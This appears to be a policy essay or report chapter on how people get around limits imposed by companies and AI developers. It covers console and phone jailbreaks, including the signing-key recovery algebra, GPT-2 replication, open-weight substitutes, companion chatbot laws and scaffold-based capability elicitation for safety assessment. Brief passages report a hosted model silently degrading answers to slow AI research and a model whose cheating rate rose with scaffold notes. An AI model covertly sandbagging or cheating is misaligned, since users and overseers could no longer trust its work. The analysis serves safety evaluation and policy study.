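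Public workarounds took several months. In August 2010, a USB device appeared that let owners run copied games and unapproved software, and by October hobbyists had used the same flaw to start Linux again. In December, a group called fail0verflow showed that the damage went much deeper. Sony signed approved software with a private key, and every console checked the signature. In simplified form, the signature on a piece of software with the numerical fingerprint *z* includes a number

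$$s=\frac{z+r\,d}{k}$$

where *d* is the private key, *k* should be a new random number each time, and *r* is a public number derived from *k*. Sony had used the same *k* repeatedly, so *r* was the same too. From two signatures, anyone could calculate

$$k=\frac{z_1-z_2}{s_1-s_2},\qquad d=\frac{s_1k-z_1}{r}$$

For example, if two programs have fingerprints 8 and 2, signatures 6 and 4, and *r* = 2, then *k* = 6 / 2 = 3 and *d* = (18 − 8) / 2 = 5. The real calculation uses enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, but the algebra is the same. Once outsiders had the key, they could sign software that existing consoles would accept as Sony's own. Hotz published one of the most important keys in January 2011. Sony sued him and members of fail0verflow that month and settled with Hotz in the spring, but the key stayed public.

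Fail0verflow argued that the console had stayed secure for years because the people most capable of breaking it could already run Linux on it. By this argument, Sony gave those people a reason to attack when it removed Linux, and people who wanted free games could use the results. The timing only partly supports this. Hotz published his first attack before Sony removed Linux from existing consoles, although Sony had already left it out of a new model in 2009.

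### The Xbox One's developer mode

Microsoft took the opposite approach with the Xbox One, launched in November 2013. In 2016, it introduced an official developer mode that let the owner of an ordinary console register as a developer for about $19 and run homemade software, including programs that imitate older consoles. The software ran in a separate mode that couldn't start commercial games, so it was little help to anyone who wanted to copy those games.

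The first widely used public attack that let owners run unapproved code outside developer mode appeared in 2024, more than ten years after the console's launch. Developer mode, which many people credit for the delay, gave hobbyists most of what they wanted, but it can't be the whole explanation because the console had already gone more than two years without a public break when the mode arrived. Microsoft had also designed the hardware to resist attacks by its own customers, and many Xbox games were available on PCs, where they were easier to copy.

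The official route worked well because Microsoft could separate what hobbyists wanted from what it wanted to protect. An AI developer can do the same with a limit that exists to control costs, as Anthropic does with API credits. If the capability itself is dangerous, the developer can only give an official version to people it has checked. Anthropic does this for some cybersecurity work, and the owner of Conflict Simulations asked for something similar for games.

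### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that gamers had trouble finding any. On February 25, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed roughly in half. The company said it wanted the cards to reach gamers. It also began selling separate cards for miners, so the limiter helped it divide its market. Games still ran at full speed, but gamers who mined in their spare time lost income.

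Nvidia itself defeated the first version of the limiter in mid-March, less than three weeks after the card's release, by publishing a test version of its driver that left the limiter out. It withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. Starting in late May, Nvidia sold several other cards with an improved limiter. By August, mining programs could recover about 70% of full speed on these cards, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed.

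The improved limiter lasted almost a year before anyone fully defeated it. On September 15, 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, and Nvidia then dropped the limiter. Miners had full speed on the later cards for only about four of the sixteen months between the cards' release and the switch. For most of that time, the cards were worth less to miners than unrestricted ones, though many miners bought them anyway. The limiter did not have to be permanent, because Nvidia needed it only while Ethereum mining was profitable.

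### Jailbreaking the iPhone

When Apple released the iPhone on June 29, 2007, owners could run only Apple's own apps and websites. Within weeks, hackers got into its file system, and they soon installed their own programs. This became known as jailbreaking, years before people used the word for AI models. In October, Apple announced it would let outside developers write apps, and the App Store opened in July 2008, about a year after the first jailbreak.

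Apple adopted many features that jailbreakers had popularized, including home-screen wallpapers in 2010 and quick access to common settings in 2013. It redesigned notifications in 2011, just after hiring the developer of a popular alternative notification system for jailbroken iPhones. Apple had surely planned some of these features anyway, but each one gave ordinary owners one less reason to jailbreak, and interest in jailbreaking declined through the 2010s.

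Apple kept closing the flaws that jailbreaks used, and it argued that jailbreaking harmed security and reliability. US law gave it little help after July 2010, when the Copyright Office declared that jailbreaking a phone to run lawful apps didn't violate the ban on breaking digital locks. Owners could also keep their jailbreak by refusing an update, but they then missed its security fixes. In 2019, a researcher published an attack on code permanently built into the chips of millions of Apple's phones. Apple could fix the flaw only by selling new phones.

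A company can add the features that made a workaround popular and still keep the limit that earns it money. Apple added such features much sooner than it gave up control of app distribution. It allowed rival app stores on iPhones in the European Union only in March 2024, when a new law required it.

### GPT-2

When OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It held back the largest, with 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use that version to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Unlike the limits on game consoles and graphics cards, this one had safety as its stated purpose. OpenAI released two intermediate versions in May and August, which gave it time to look for misuse at each step.

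Outsiders rebuilt the large model from OpenAI's published description, because they had no copy whose flaws they could exploit. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had trained a version, but he decided not to release it after discussions with OpenAI and others. On August 22, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, published a model of the same size, built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that withholding the model could only delay its spread, because many others could rebuild it too, while publishing it would help researchers learn to detect its output.

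The replication came a little over six months after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI published the original model on November 5, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay may have prevented some harm, or the model may never have been very dangerous. Either way, the delay could not have lasted long. In July 2024, the researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced a model of GPT-2's size and quality in a day for $672, about one seventy-fourth of the 2019 cost.

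### How long the limits lasted

The times below run from the day the company imposed the limit to the first public workaround. They include Bing's conversation cap for comparison.

| Limit | Start | First public workaround | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Apple's apps on the iPhone | June 2007 | July 2007 | Weeks |
| No unapproved code on the Xbox One outside developer mode | November 2013 | 2024 | Over 10 years |
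| No large GPT-2 | February 2019 | August 2019, a replica | 6 months |
| No Linux on the PlayStation 3 | April 2010 | August 2010 for other software, October for Linux | 4 to 6 months |
| Nvidia's first limiter | February 2021 | March 2021, by Nvidia's own mistake | Under 3 weeks |
| Nvidia's improved limiter | May 2021 | August 2021 in part, May 2022 in full | 3 months, almost 1 year |
| Bing's 5-turn cap | February 2023 | By March 2023, with lost detail | Under 2 weeks |

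The typical limit probably lasts longer than these did, because these are famous cases and companies have imposed many limits that nobody cared enough to break. The first workaround may also be poor or hard to use. Still, people got around most of these limits within a year, and the quickest workarounds came from a company's mistake or needed little technical skill.

### Devices and hosted models

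Apple, Sony and Nvidia sold customers complete machines, and Rockstar sold a complete game. Owners could refuse updates, and hardware flaws lasted for the life of the product, whereas the developer of a hosted model keeps control of it.

This control makes it easy to impose limits, including bad ones. Sony had to write, test and distribute an update, and owners could read about it before installing it. Anthropic added two sentences on its side, and the owner of Conflict Simulations found out when Claude refused to work. Hosting also lets a company hide a limit, as Anthropic did at first with Fable 5's restrictions on AI research. Willison (2026) objected that the model was silently corrupting its replies to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Hiding a limit may delay workarounds, but it gives users reason to suspect that any poor answer is deliberate.

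Open-weight models give users back some of the device owner's advantages, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can see or stop what people do with them. Koebler and VPNLab.io both report that people who reverse engineer their devices are moving to these models, and Koebler expects that many who would benefit most from reverse engineering will be unable to do it as a result. Junaid replaced Claude Sonnet with Qwen and GLM models for coding. He uses them through a service that connects customers to many providers, so he doesn't need a powerful computer. If one provider bans him, he can often find the same model at another.

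These are individual reports, and nobody has counted how many people switched or how many went back. But a substitute doesn't have to match the best hosted model. Someone who wants to remove advertising from a television only needs a model good enough for that job, even if Fable is better at most other jobs.

The lag between hosted and open-weight models therefore sets a rough maximum on how long a hosted limit can be effective against people who are willing to switch. If open-weight models can do a task *L* months after hosted models first could, and the developer restricts the task after *t* months, the restriction can last at most *L* − *t* months before a substitute is available. With an eight-month lag, that is up to eight months if the developer withholds the capability from the start, but at most two if it notices the problem and restricts the task six months after release.

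## What users lose and gain outside the official product

People who leave an official app to escape one limit usually lose several safeguards as well. How many they lose depends on what they use instead. Someone who calls the same model through its API still sends messages to the developer's servers, while someone who runs an open-weight model at home can keep the whole conversation on their own computer.

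### Which safeguards survive

| Safeguard in the official app | Same model through the API | Open-weight model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis responses trained into the model | Kept | Depends on the new model |
| Crisis tools in the app, such as break reminders | Lost, unless the scaffold replaces them | Lost, unless the scaffold replaces them |
| Age checks | Mostly lost | Lost |
| Abuse monitoring and classifiers on the server | Largely kept | Lost |
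| Security updates | Kept for the server, but the user maintains the scaffold | The user maintains everything |
| Someone to hold responsible | The developer, for the model | Possibly nobody |

OpenAI trains its model to respond safely to people in distress, and the API version has that training too. The ChatGPT app adds other protections, including the router for emotional conversations and the safety summaries. Suppose the model alone gives unsafe replies to 4% of messages from people in crisis, and the app's protections prevent half of these. Someone who moves to the API and keeps the same model would then get unsafe replies to 4% of such messages instead of 2%. Switching to a different model could raise or lower the rate much more, since models varied so widely in the experiment with a simulated delusional user.

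A developer can see who pays for an API account but not who is typing, so a child using a parent's account looks like an adult. Users lose less of the monitoring, because developers such as Anthropic also keep records of API traffic. But this monitoring mostly protects other people, such as the targets of fraud or cyberattacks, and a developer watching for hackers may not notice that a lonely customer is getting worse.

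Many users would count the end of monitoring as a gain. With a local model, they can talk about sex, illness or suicidal thoughts without any company storing the conversation. They can also read and correct the stored memories, and nobody can retire the model. However, without monitoring, nobody else can notice an emergency. A scaffold could include a crisis detector that runs on the user's computer, but the user would have to want one and could switch it off.

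The official safeguards sometimes fail badly, too. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to a press release from the California State Senate, the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he did. Whether someone is less safe outside the app therefore depends on how well the app's protections work.

### Do-it-yourself insulin delivery

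The best evidence that rebuilding can make people safer comes from type 1 diabetes. People with it make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. Too little insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood, and too much causes low blood sugar (hypoglycemia), which can be fatal when severe.

An automated system connects a glucose sensor to the pump. Every few minutes, software reads the sensor, predicts where the person's glucose is heading and adjusts the insulin. In simplified form, the extra insulin needed is

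$$\text{extra insulin}=\frac{G-S\,I-T}{S}$$

where *G* is the current glucose level, *I* is the insulin still active in the body, *S* is how far one unit lowers glucose, and *T* is the target. With a glucose level of 200, one active unit, a sensitivity of 40 and a target of 100, the result is (200 − 40 − 100) / 40 = 1.5 units. The real software also takes account of meals and recent trends, and recalculates with each new reading.

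Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her partner developed such software before any company sold an automated system. They made it open source in 2015, and by 2022 thousands of people worldwide were using such systems, according to The Hospitalist (2022). MedTech Dive notes that manufacturers were developing systems more slowly than some had expected. Unlike NightScout, Lewis's software acted on the sensor's readings, so a mistake could hurt someone within hours.

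In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned against using any unapproved devices or algorithms, according to The Hospitalist. The agency had received a report of a patient who needed medical treatment after an unauthorized combination of devices repeatedly gave glucose readings that were too high and delivered too much insulin. The danger was real, but we can't tell from the warning whether people who built these systems were worse off on average than people who managed without one.

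### The CREATE trial

The CREATE trial addressed that question in New Zealand. Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, randomly assigned 97 people, 48 of them children, to two groups. One group used a modified version of AndroidAPS, an open-source phone app based on the algorithm Lewis had helped create. The control group used a glucose sensor and a pump that didn't communicate, so the pump couldn't adjust insulin delivery automatically. The main outcome was the share of time that people's glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per deciliter.

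| Group | People | Time in range at the start | Time in range at 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source system | 44 | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Sensor and ordinary pump | 53 | 57.7% | 54.5% |

After adjustment, the open-source group spent 14 percentage points more time in the target range (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or 3 hours and 21 minutes more per day. The benefit was similar in children and adults. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis, and according to AJMC, hypoglycemia overall didn't increase. Two people in the open-source group withdrew because of connection problems.

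The trial was too small to rule out rare severe events. Forty-four people over 24 weeks is about 20 years of use. When no events occur in *N* years of use, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*N* a year, which here is 0.15, or about one severe event every seven years of use. The trial also compared the open-source system with an ordinary pump, so it doesn't show whether that system was better than a commercial automated one. Lewis was one of the researchers, and the participants knew which system they had, though a sensor reading is harder to influence than a questionnaire answer.

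Most participants had never used an automated system, so the benefit wasn't limited to enthusiasts. But they all used the same version of the software with the same type of pump and sensor. The trial is therefore strong evidence for the software, but weaker evidence for the systems people assemble at home.

ACP's *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023) summarizes a commentary noting that, without FDA approval, open-source insulin delivery systems depended on clinicians willing to learn from their patients and support them. The builders had given regulators and manufacturers something to test, and in January 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, an automated system that grew out of another open-source project.

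### Do AI builders have the same advantages?

The insulin builders could measure success reliably. A sensor reads the user's glucose level about every five minutes, and doctors agree on what that level should be, so a user who changes a setting can find out within days whether it helped. The builders also designed the software so that if it loses contact with the pump, its last temporary adjustment expires and the pump returns to the rate that the user and their doctor programmed. AndroidAPS requires new users to complete a series of learning tasks before it will control the pump by itself.

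People with diabetes can check a number to see how well their pump is working, but companion builders have to rely on their own impressions. A person may feel better after every conversation while seeing less of their friends each month. The harm can also impair their judgment, so someone whose companion is reinforcing a delusion may report that it has never worked better.

Some companion builders also choose to monitor their systems less. Feng and colleagues interviewed a woman who worked hard to connect an email tool so that her companion could write to pen pals without her reading the letters, which she regarded as part of "his own life". But the letters went to real people. The researchers suggest that users needn't review everything an agent writes for itself, but should always be able to inspect its records about them and anything it does that affects others. That is a sensible minimum,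 but such access wouldn't show users whether the companion was good for them.

Agent builders are closer to the insulin community. They can count how many emails an agent filed correctly, how much it spent and how often it acted without permission. They share code, and outsiders have found serious flaws in OpenClaw that the project then fixed. But an agent with access to email can fail in many more ways than an insulin pump, and attackers try to exploit it. Its mistakes can also hurt people who never agreed to the experiment, whereas the insulin builders mostly risked their own health or their children's.

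Companions are also harder to test in a trial. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

$$n\approx\frac{16}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the expected effect divided by the usual spread between people. In CREATE, the effect was about as large as the spread, so *d* was about 1 and even 16 people per group could have been enough to detect it. If a companion changed loneliness by a fifth of the usual spread, a trial would need about 400 people per group. That is feasible for a large company but difficult for a group of volunteers.

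Finally, pump makers hadn't finished their automated insulin systems, and none had decided that patients were safer without one. People who built their own AI agents in 2023 were working around a similar gap. The insulin case gives much less support to someone who removes a restriction that a developer imposed because the capability had already hurt people. Such a restriction may still do more harm than good, but the builder would need evidence of that.

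### Wellbeing after a companion changes or disappears

Losing a companion distresses some people. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite earlier research that found depression and traumatic responses among Replika users after the February 2023 update, and report that several users called Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s "absolute hell". Even people who choose to leave can struggle. One married father deleted an app in which he role-played as a prince with a loyal knight, because the fantasy was taking up more and more of his time. He wrote that he knew she was "just lines of code" but felt empty afterwards.

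These accounts are good evidence that the distress exists and of what it feels like, but they can't show how common it is, how long it lasts or whether the person would have been better off keeping the companion. People who felt relieved, or hardly noticed, had little reason to post. In a random sample of 500 posts from five companion forums, Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that 10% discussed an ending of some kind. That figure is a share of posts, so it can't be used to estimate how many users were harmed by an ending.

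Lee and colleagues received 502 survey responses and kept only 43 after removing spam and answers of doubtful quality. They present the survey as a complement to their interviews and don't claim that it represents companion users in general.

Evidence about wellbeing would require measurements of the same people before and after a removal, along with a group that kept its companion. Suppose that wellbeing scores fell from 60 to 52 among people who lost a companion and from 61 to 58 among similar people who didn't. The estimated effect of the loss would be

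(52 − 60) − (58 − 61) = −5

and not −8, because some of the decline would have happened anyway. The control group mattered in CREATE for the same reason. Its members' time in range fell slightly, so a study of the open-source group alone would have missed part of the benefit.

OpenAI could have collected such data when it retired GPT-4o, because business customers kept the model in their Custom GPTs for seven weeks after ordinary users lost it. Randomly delaying the removal for some ordinary subscribers would have given a better comparison. No such study appears to exist for any AI companion, so the claims that removals protect users and that they devastate them are equally poorly supported.

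Distress after a removal also does not show that the companion had been good for the person, because losing a harmful dependence can be painful too. To judge the effects of a removal, researchers would have to follow people for months and look at sleep, work and friendships as well as grief.

It is equally uncertain whether rebuilding helps. Some of the people Feng and colleagues interviewed found it rewarding, but it could also bring new disappointments. One woman felt hurt when her companion failed to remember her, even though she knew the cause was an engineering problem. Another spent a long time fixing code and lowering her expectations, but the companion no longer resembled the personality she had known, and she eventually put it aside. A third lost patience with repeated errors and began to use a different model more. These users could lose their companion again with each bug or model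 update.

### California's rules for companion chatbots

California requires more safeguards for companion chatbots than most places do. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. In *Adam's Law*, an analysis from the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude that this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects it to remain unclear which ones.

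SB 243 places its duties on the operator, meaning whoever offers a companion chatbot platform to people in California. Operators must:

- tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service
- warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors
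- report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals they made

Operators who know a user is a minor must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. ZwillGen suggested in an earlier article that operators may need to monitor conversations in real time to meet the crisis requirement.

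The legislature has already replaced part of this. On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. From July 1, 2027, a chatbot open to children must by default:

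- have persistent memory switched off, with some exceptions
- send no push notifications
- limit a continuous session to one hour
- limit total use to two hours a day

Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

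The new defaults restrict memory, unprompted contact and conversation length, the same capabilities that users have learned to rebuild. The law's memory provisions refer to the risk that a chatbot's protections will degrade and mention limits on long conversations as one possible control.

The change in the law also seems to leave a gap. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the replacement duties don't start until July 1. Read literally, the text doesn't require break reminders for minors in between, though the crisis protocol for users of all ages continues. Another bill, SB 300, would have tightened the rules on sexual content, but the Assembly moved it to the inactive file on August 30, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026).

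### The missing operator

Both California laws depend on there being an operator, and neither mentions systems that people build for themselves. Who counts as an operator depends on the arrangement.

Under SB 243, a paid service such as just4o.chat is an operator if it has users in California and its chatbot meets the definition, even though OpenAI made the model. Bass, Berry & Sims, a law firm, stresses that the law applies to anyone who makes a covered chatbot available, not just to developers. A hobbyist who hosts a companion chatbot for strangers could therefore have the same duties as a company, although Adam's Law exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its audits until 2032.

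It is harder to say who is responsible when someone builds a companion for their own use. The builder could be described as making the chatbot available to themselves, but then they would have to publish a suicide-prevention protocol for themselves and would have nobody else to sue. A claim against the developer that sells API access would be more useful. But that developer can argue that somebody else made the companion, because a model called through an API has no memory between calls and so arguably can't sustain a relationship until the user adds memory. The scaffold's author can make the same argument because they supply the memory but no AI system, and so can the publisher of an open-weight model, who supplies only a file.

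Courts may reject some of these arguments. SB 243 also leaves other legal duties in place, so an injured person could still bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim against a developer. But they could not rely on the law's specific duties, such as the requirement to have a crisis protocol, which make a case easier to prove. China's rules have a similar limit because they cover only services offered to the public.

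The age rules have the same weakness. Under a separate California law, operating systems will collect a user's age at account setup and pass an age bracket to the apps the user downloads. An app's developer must request this information. If a teenager runs a private scaffold, that duty falls on the teenager, who is its only developer.

Some missing duties matter more than others. Feng and colleagues point out that SB 243 focuses on ensuring users know they are talking to an AI, which the people they interviewed already knew. Someone who has written their companion's memory files hardly needs that notice but might badly need a crisis referral.

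Adam's Law may also leave more young people without any operator's protections. Operators that exclude children avoid most of its requirements, so some will probably do that instead of building the protections. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) records that Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 partly because it might have led to a total ban on minors using these products. Teenagers who lose access may stop using companions, lie about their age or find a tool with no operator, and nobody yet knows how many will do each.

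Legislators could extend some duties to people who publish companion scaffolds, but those people would have trouble complying. A volunteer who posts code on GitHub doesn't receive the conversations, so they can't count crisis referrals or alert a parent. The volunteer could include a crisis message and a session limit by default. Users could delete both, though many people never change a default.

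## Counting workarounds in a safety assessment

If only the user operates a private scaffold, the model's developer may be the last company that can take it into account. The developer has to do so mainly before release, when it tests the model and decides which limits to impose.

Testing a model only inside the official app understates what users can get from it. If a model in a $20 ChatGPT plan loses track halfway through a long research task, a tester might conclude that it can't do the task. Through the API, the same model may have a context window four times as large, and a user can add a file of notes and a timer. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out everything a model can do. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that good elicitation helps evaluators avoid underestimating models, since prompts and tools can improve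 a model long after its training.

### What improvements after training are worth

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the general case for counting such improvements. They reviewed techniques that developers or users can apply to a finished model, including tools, prompts, scaffolds and a small amount of extra training. The techniques improve different skills, and a gain of ten points on a math test can't be compared directly with ten points on a coding test. The team therefore converted each gain into the extra training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) that would have produced the same improvement:

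$$\text{compute-equivalent gain}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

Here *C* is the compute used to train the model, and *C′* is the compute a similar model would need to match the improved model's score without the technique. A gain of 5 means the technique raised the score on that test as much as training with five times the compute would have.

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, math and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the tools improved Toolformer's results on those tests more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% as much compute as its original training.

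| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | over 20 on several tests | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Retrieving similar text from a database | over 43 on one test, lower on others | under 3.3% | up to 1.1 times |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
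| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a math test | 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. GPT-4's training compute cost an estimated $50 million, so many more people can improve a frontier model than can train one.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from papers by other researchers, who had reason to choose tests that made their methods look good. A figure can also be high because extra training compute hardly helps on that test. For LATS on a second test, the team had only two data points. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with about ten times the compute, and LATS scored 39 points higher than an earlier scaffold, which gives a gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400. The team called this estimate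 very uncertain.

The measure can't be applied to many agents. A model without tools can't send an email or browse a website, so no amount of training compute would let it match an agent that has them. The measure applies to LATS's gain on the coding test only because a bare model can attempt the same problems.

Even a rough figure shows a weakness in rules based on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and a scaffold with a gain of 5 then becomes popular. On the tasks where the scaffold helps, the model performs like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, but its training compute is still below the threshold.

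### The safety buffer

Davidson and colleagues concluded that evaluators should run safety tests with the best available improvements and still treat the results as a lower bound, because people will find better ones. Developers could then add a safety buffer, a margin in the risk assessment for capabilities that users may add after release. With a buffer, protective measures start before the model reaches the level of capability that the developer considers dangerous.

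The paper credits Anthropic's 2023 safety policy with an early version. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered a warning threshold met if the model passed half the tasks. A 10% success rate may sound harmless, but a scaffold can simply try again. If attempts are independent and the scaffold can recognize a success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

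1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

A developer that required a 50% success rate on single attempts would miss this.

A large buffer delays or restricts models that might have been safe. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers could use a smaller one if they monitor how customers use the API and restrict dangerous uses as they appear. Developers can do this only with hosted models, so the developer of an open-weight model has to include the whole buffer before release.

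### Newer measurements of scaffolds

Experiments suggest that the right buffer varies a good deal by model and task. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds each on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was a simple loop, and the other two made the model plan first. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6. A ten-point buffer would have been enough for GPT-5.5 but far too small for Claude Opus 4.7.

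The 28-point figure leaves out runs that a software defect had spoiled. The gap was 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. The simple loop also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, and that may explain part of the difference.

Opus gained more from planning scaffolds on the harder tasks than Anthropic's smaller models did, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Anthropic similarly found that a file-based memory helped Fable 5 more than it helped an older model.

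Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, found a limit to what scaffolds add. They gave agents up to 24 hours to solve machine-learning competition problems. By far the largest improvement came from letting the model read files, run code and see the results, rather than only write a program as text. More elaborate scaffolds added nothing significant. A single agent earned the equivalent of a competition medal on 56% of 14 tasks, compared with 52% for three agents working in parallel and 33% for three that could also message each other. The single agent also matched or beat four published scaffolds on every strong model the researchers tried, though one of those scaffolds may have helped a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B.

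Differences in setup may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Starace switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, so a scaffold that forced them to plan may have replaced reasoning that users would normally have. Brilliantov and colleagues also studied coding, for which developers train models intensively. Their result is encouraging for evaluators because it suggests that, at least in coding, a model with basic tools and plenty of time may perform nearly as well as one with a scaffold built by an expert.

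*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested one small change to the instructions of an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol. The change raised average scores in all four versions of a test with unfamiliar games and in seven of eight maze comparisons, but made little difference to command-line tasks. The agent also used more tokens with the new instructions, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of better instructions from that of more computing.

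A scaffold can even look harmful if evaluators give the model too few steps. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), a coding model limited to ten steps did worse with a scaffold than without one, and needed 75 steps to catch up.

Scaffolds can also change how safely a model behaves, though the evidence is mixed. Starace cites a study by Gringras in which scaffolds had little effect on measured safety when the question format stayed the same, across six frontier models and more than 62,000 test runs. But the notes from earlier sessions that more than doubled Opus 4.8's cheating rate were also part of a scaffold. So a developer can't assume that a model that is safe in the app will be equally safe with a year of a user's notes in its context window.

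### What the EU code and company frameworks require

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI turns much of this into commitments. The European Commission says the code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

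The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, reproduces online, applies only to the most advanced models. Developers who sign the code agree to consider the "other software into which the model may be integrated", as far as they can reasonably foresee it. Their tests must at least match the elicitation skills of the misusers they are worried about. The tests must also match the scaffolds and tools that people are likely to use, including any the developer knows people already use with similar models. A company releasing a new model after OpenClaw became popular could hardly leave always-on agents out of its tests.

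The code also requires a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability, tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and users who get around safeguards. Developers must monitor the model after release, and the code's examples include watching public forums and software repositories, where workarounds usually appear first. If new tools or uses materially change the risk, the developer must update its assessment.

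The chapter requires only an "appropriate" margin and doesn't specify its size. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. The chapter mentions public mental health only among the examples developers should draw on when looking for further risks. A developer might therefore test thoroughly whether a scaffold helps someone attack a power grid without ever testing how it affects a lonely user over 1,000 turns.

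Companies' own safety frameworks, their policies for controlling catastrophic risks, have been vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. The table shows the two criteria that matter most for workarounds.

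| Company | Tests match the efforts of likely misusers | Assessments count improvements after training |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, Meta | 50% | 25% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 10% |
| xAI, Magic, Naver, Cohere | 0% | 0% |

Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on improvements after training. Microsoft scored 50%, partly because it promised to retest its models at least every six months to account for progress in tools and additional training. Anthropic promised to consider improvements that were widely accessible. OpenAI's framework was the best on present-day elicitation but included less about how it would account for later improvements.

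The scores measure written promises, so a company may do better or worse in practice. They also involve judgment, and SaferAI, which produced them, had helped write G42's framework. Anthropic replaced its scored policy in February 2026. Still, a company that hasn't promised to count later improvements can ignore them without breaking its word.

Developers' testing was more detailed than some of the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reports with the code's requirements. It recorded practices such as flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and five attempts at each question in weapons tests.

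### How much harm remains after a limit

Better capability tests don't show whether a conversation cap or a memory limit protects people. For that, a developer needs to estimate how much of the original harm remains once some users have found a workaround. It can divide users into groups and estimate four numbers for each:

- *h*, the group's share of the harm before the limit
- *u*, its uptake, here including people who switch to another product
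- *e*, the fraction by which the limit reduces harm among those who stay
- *d*, the hazard outside the official product, relative to the hazard before the limit

A *d* of 1 means people who leave face the same hazard as before, and a *d* of 1.5 means they face 50% more.

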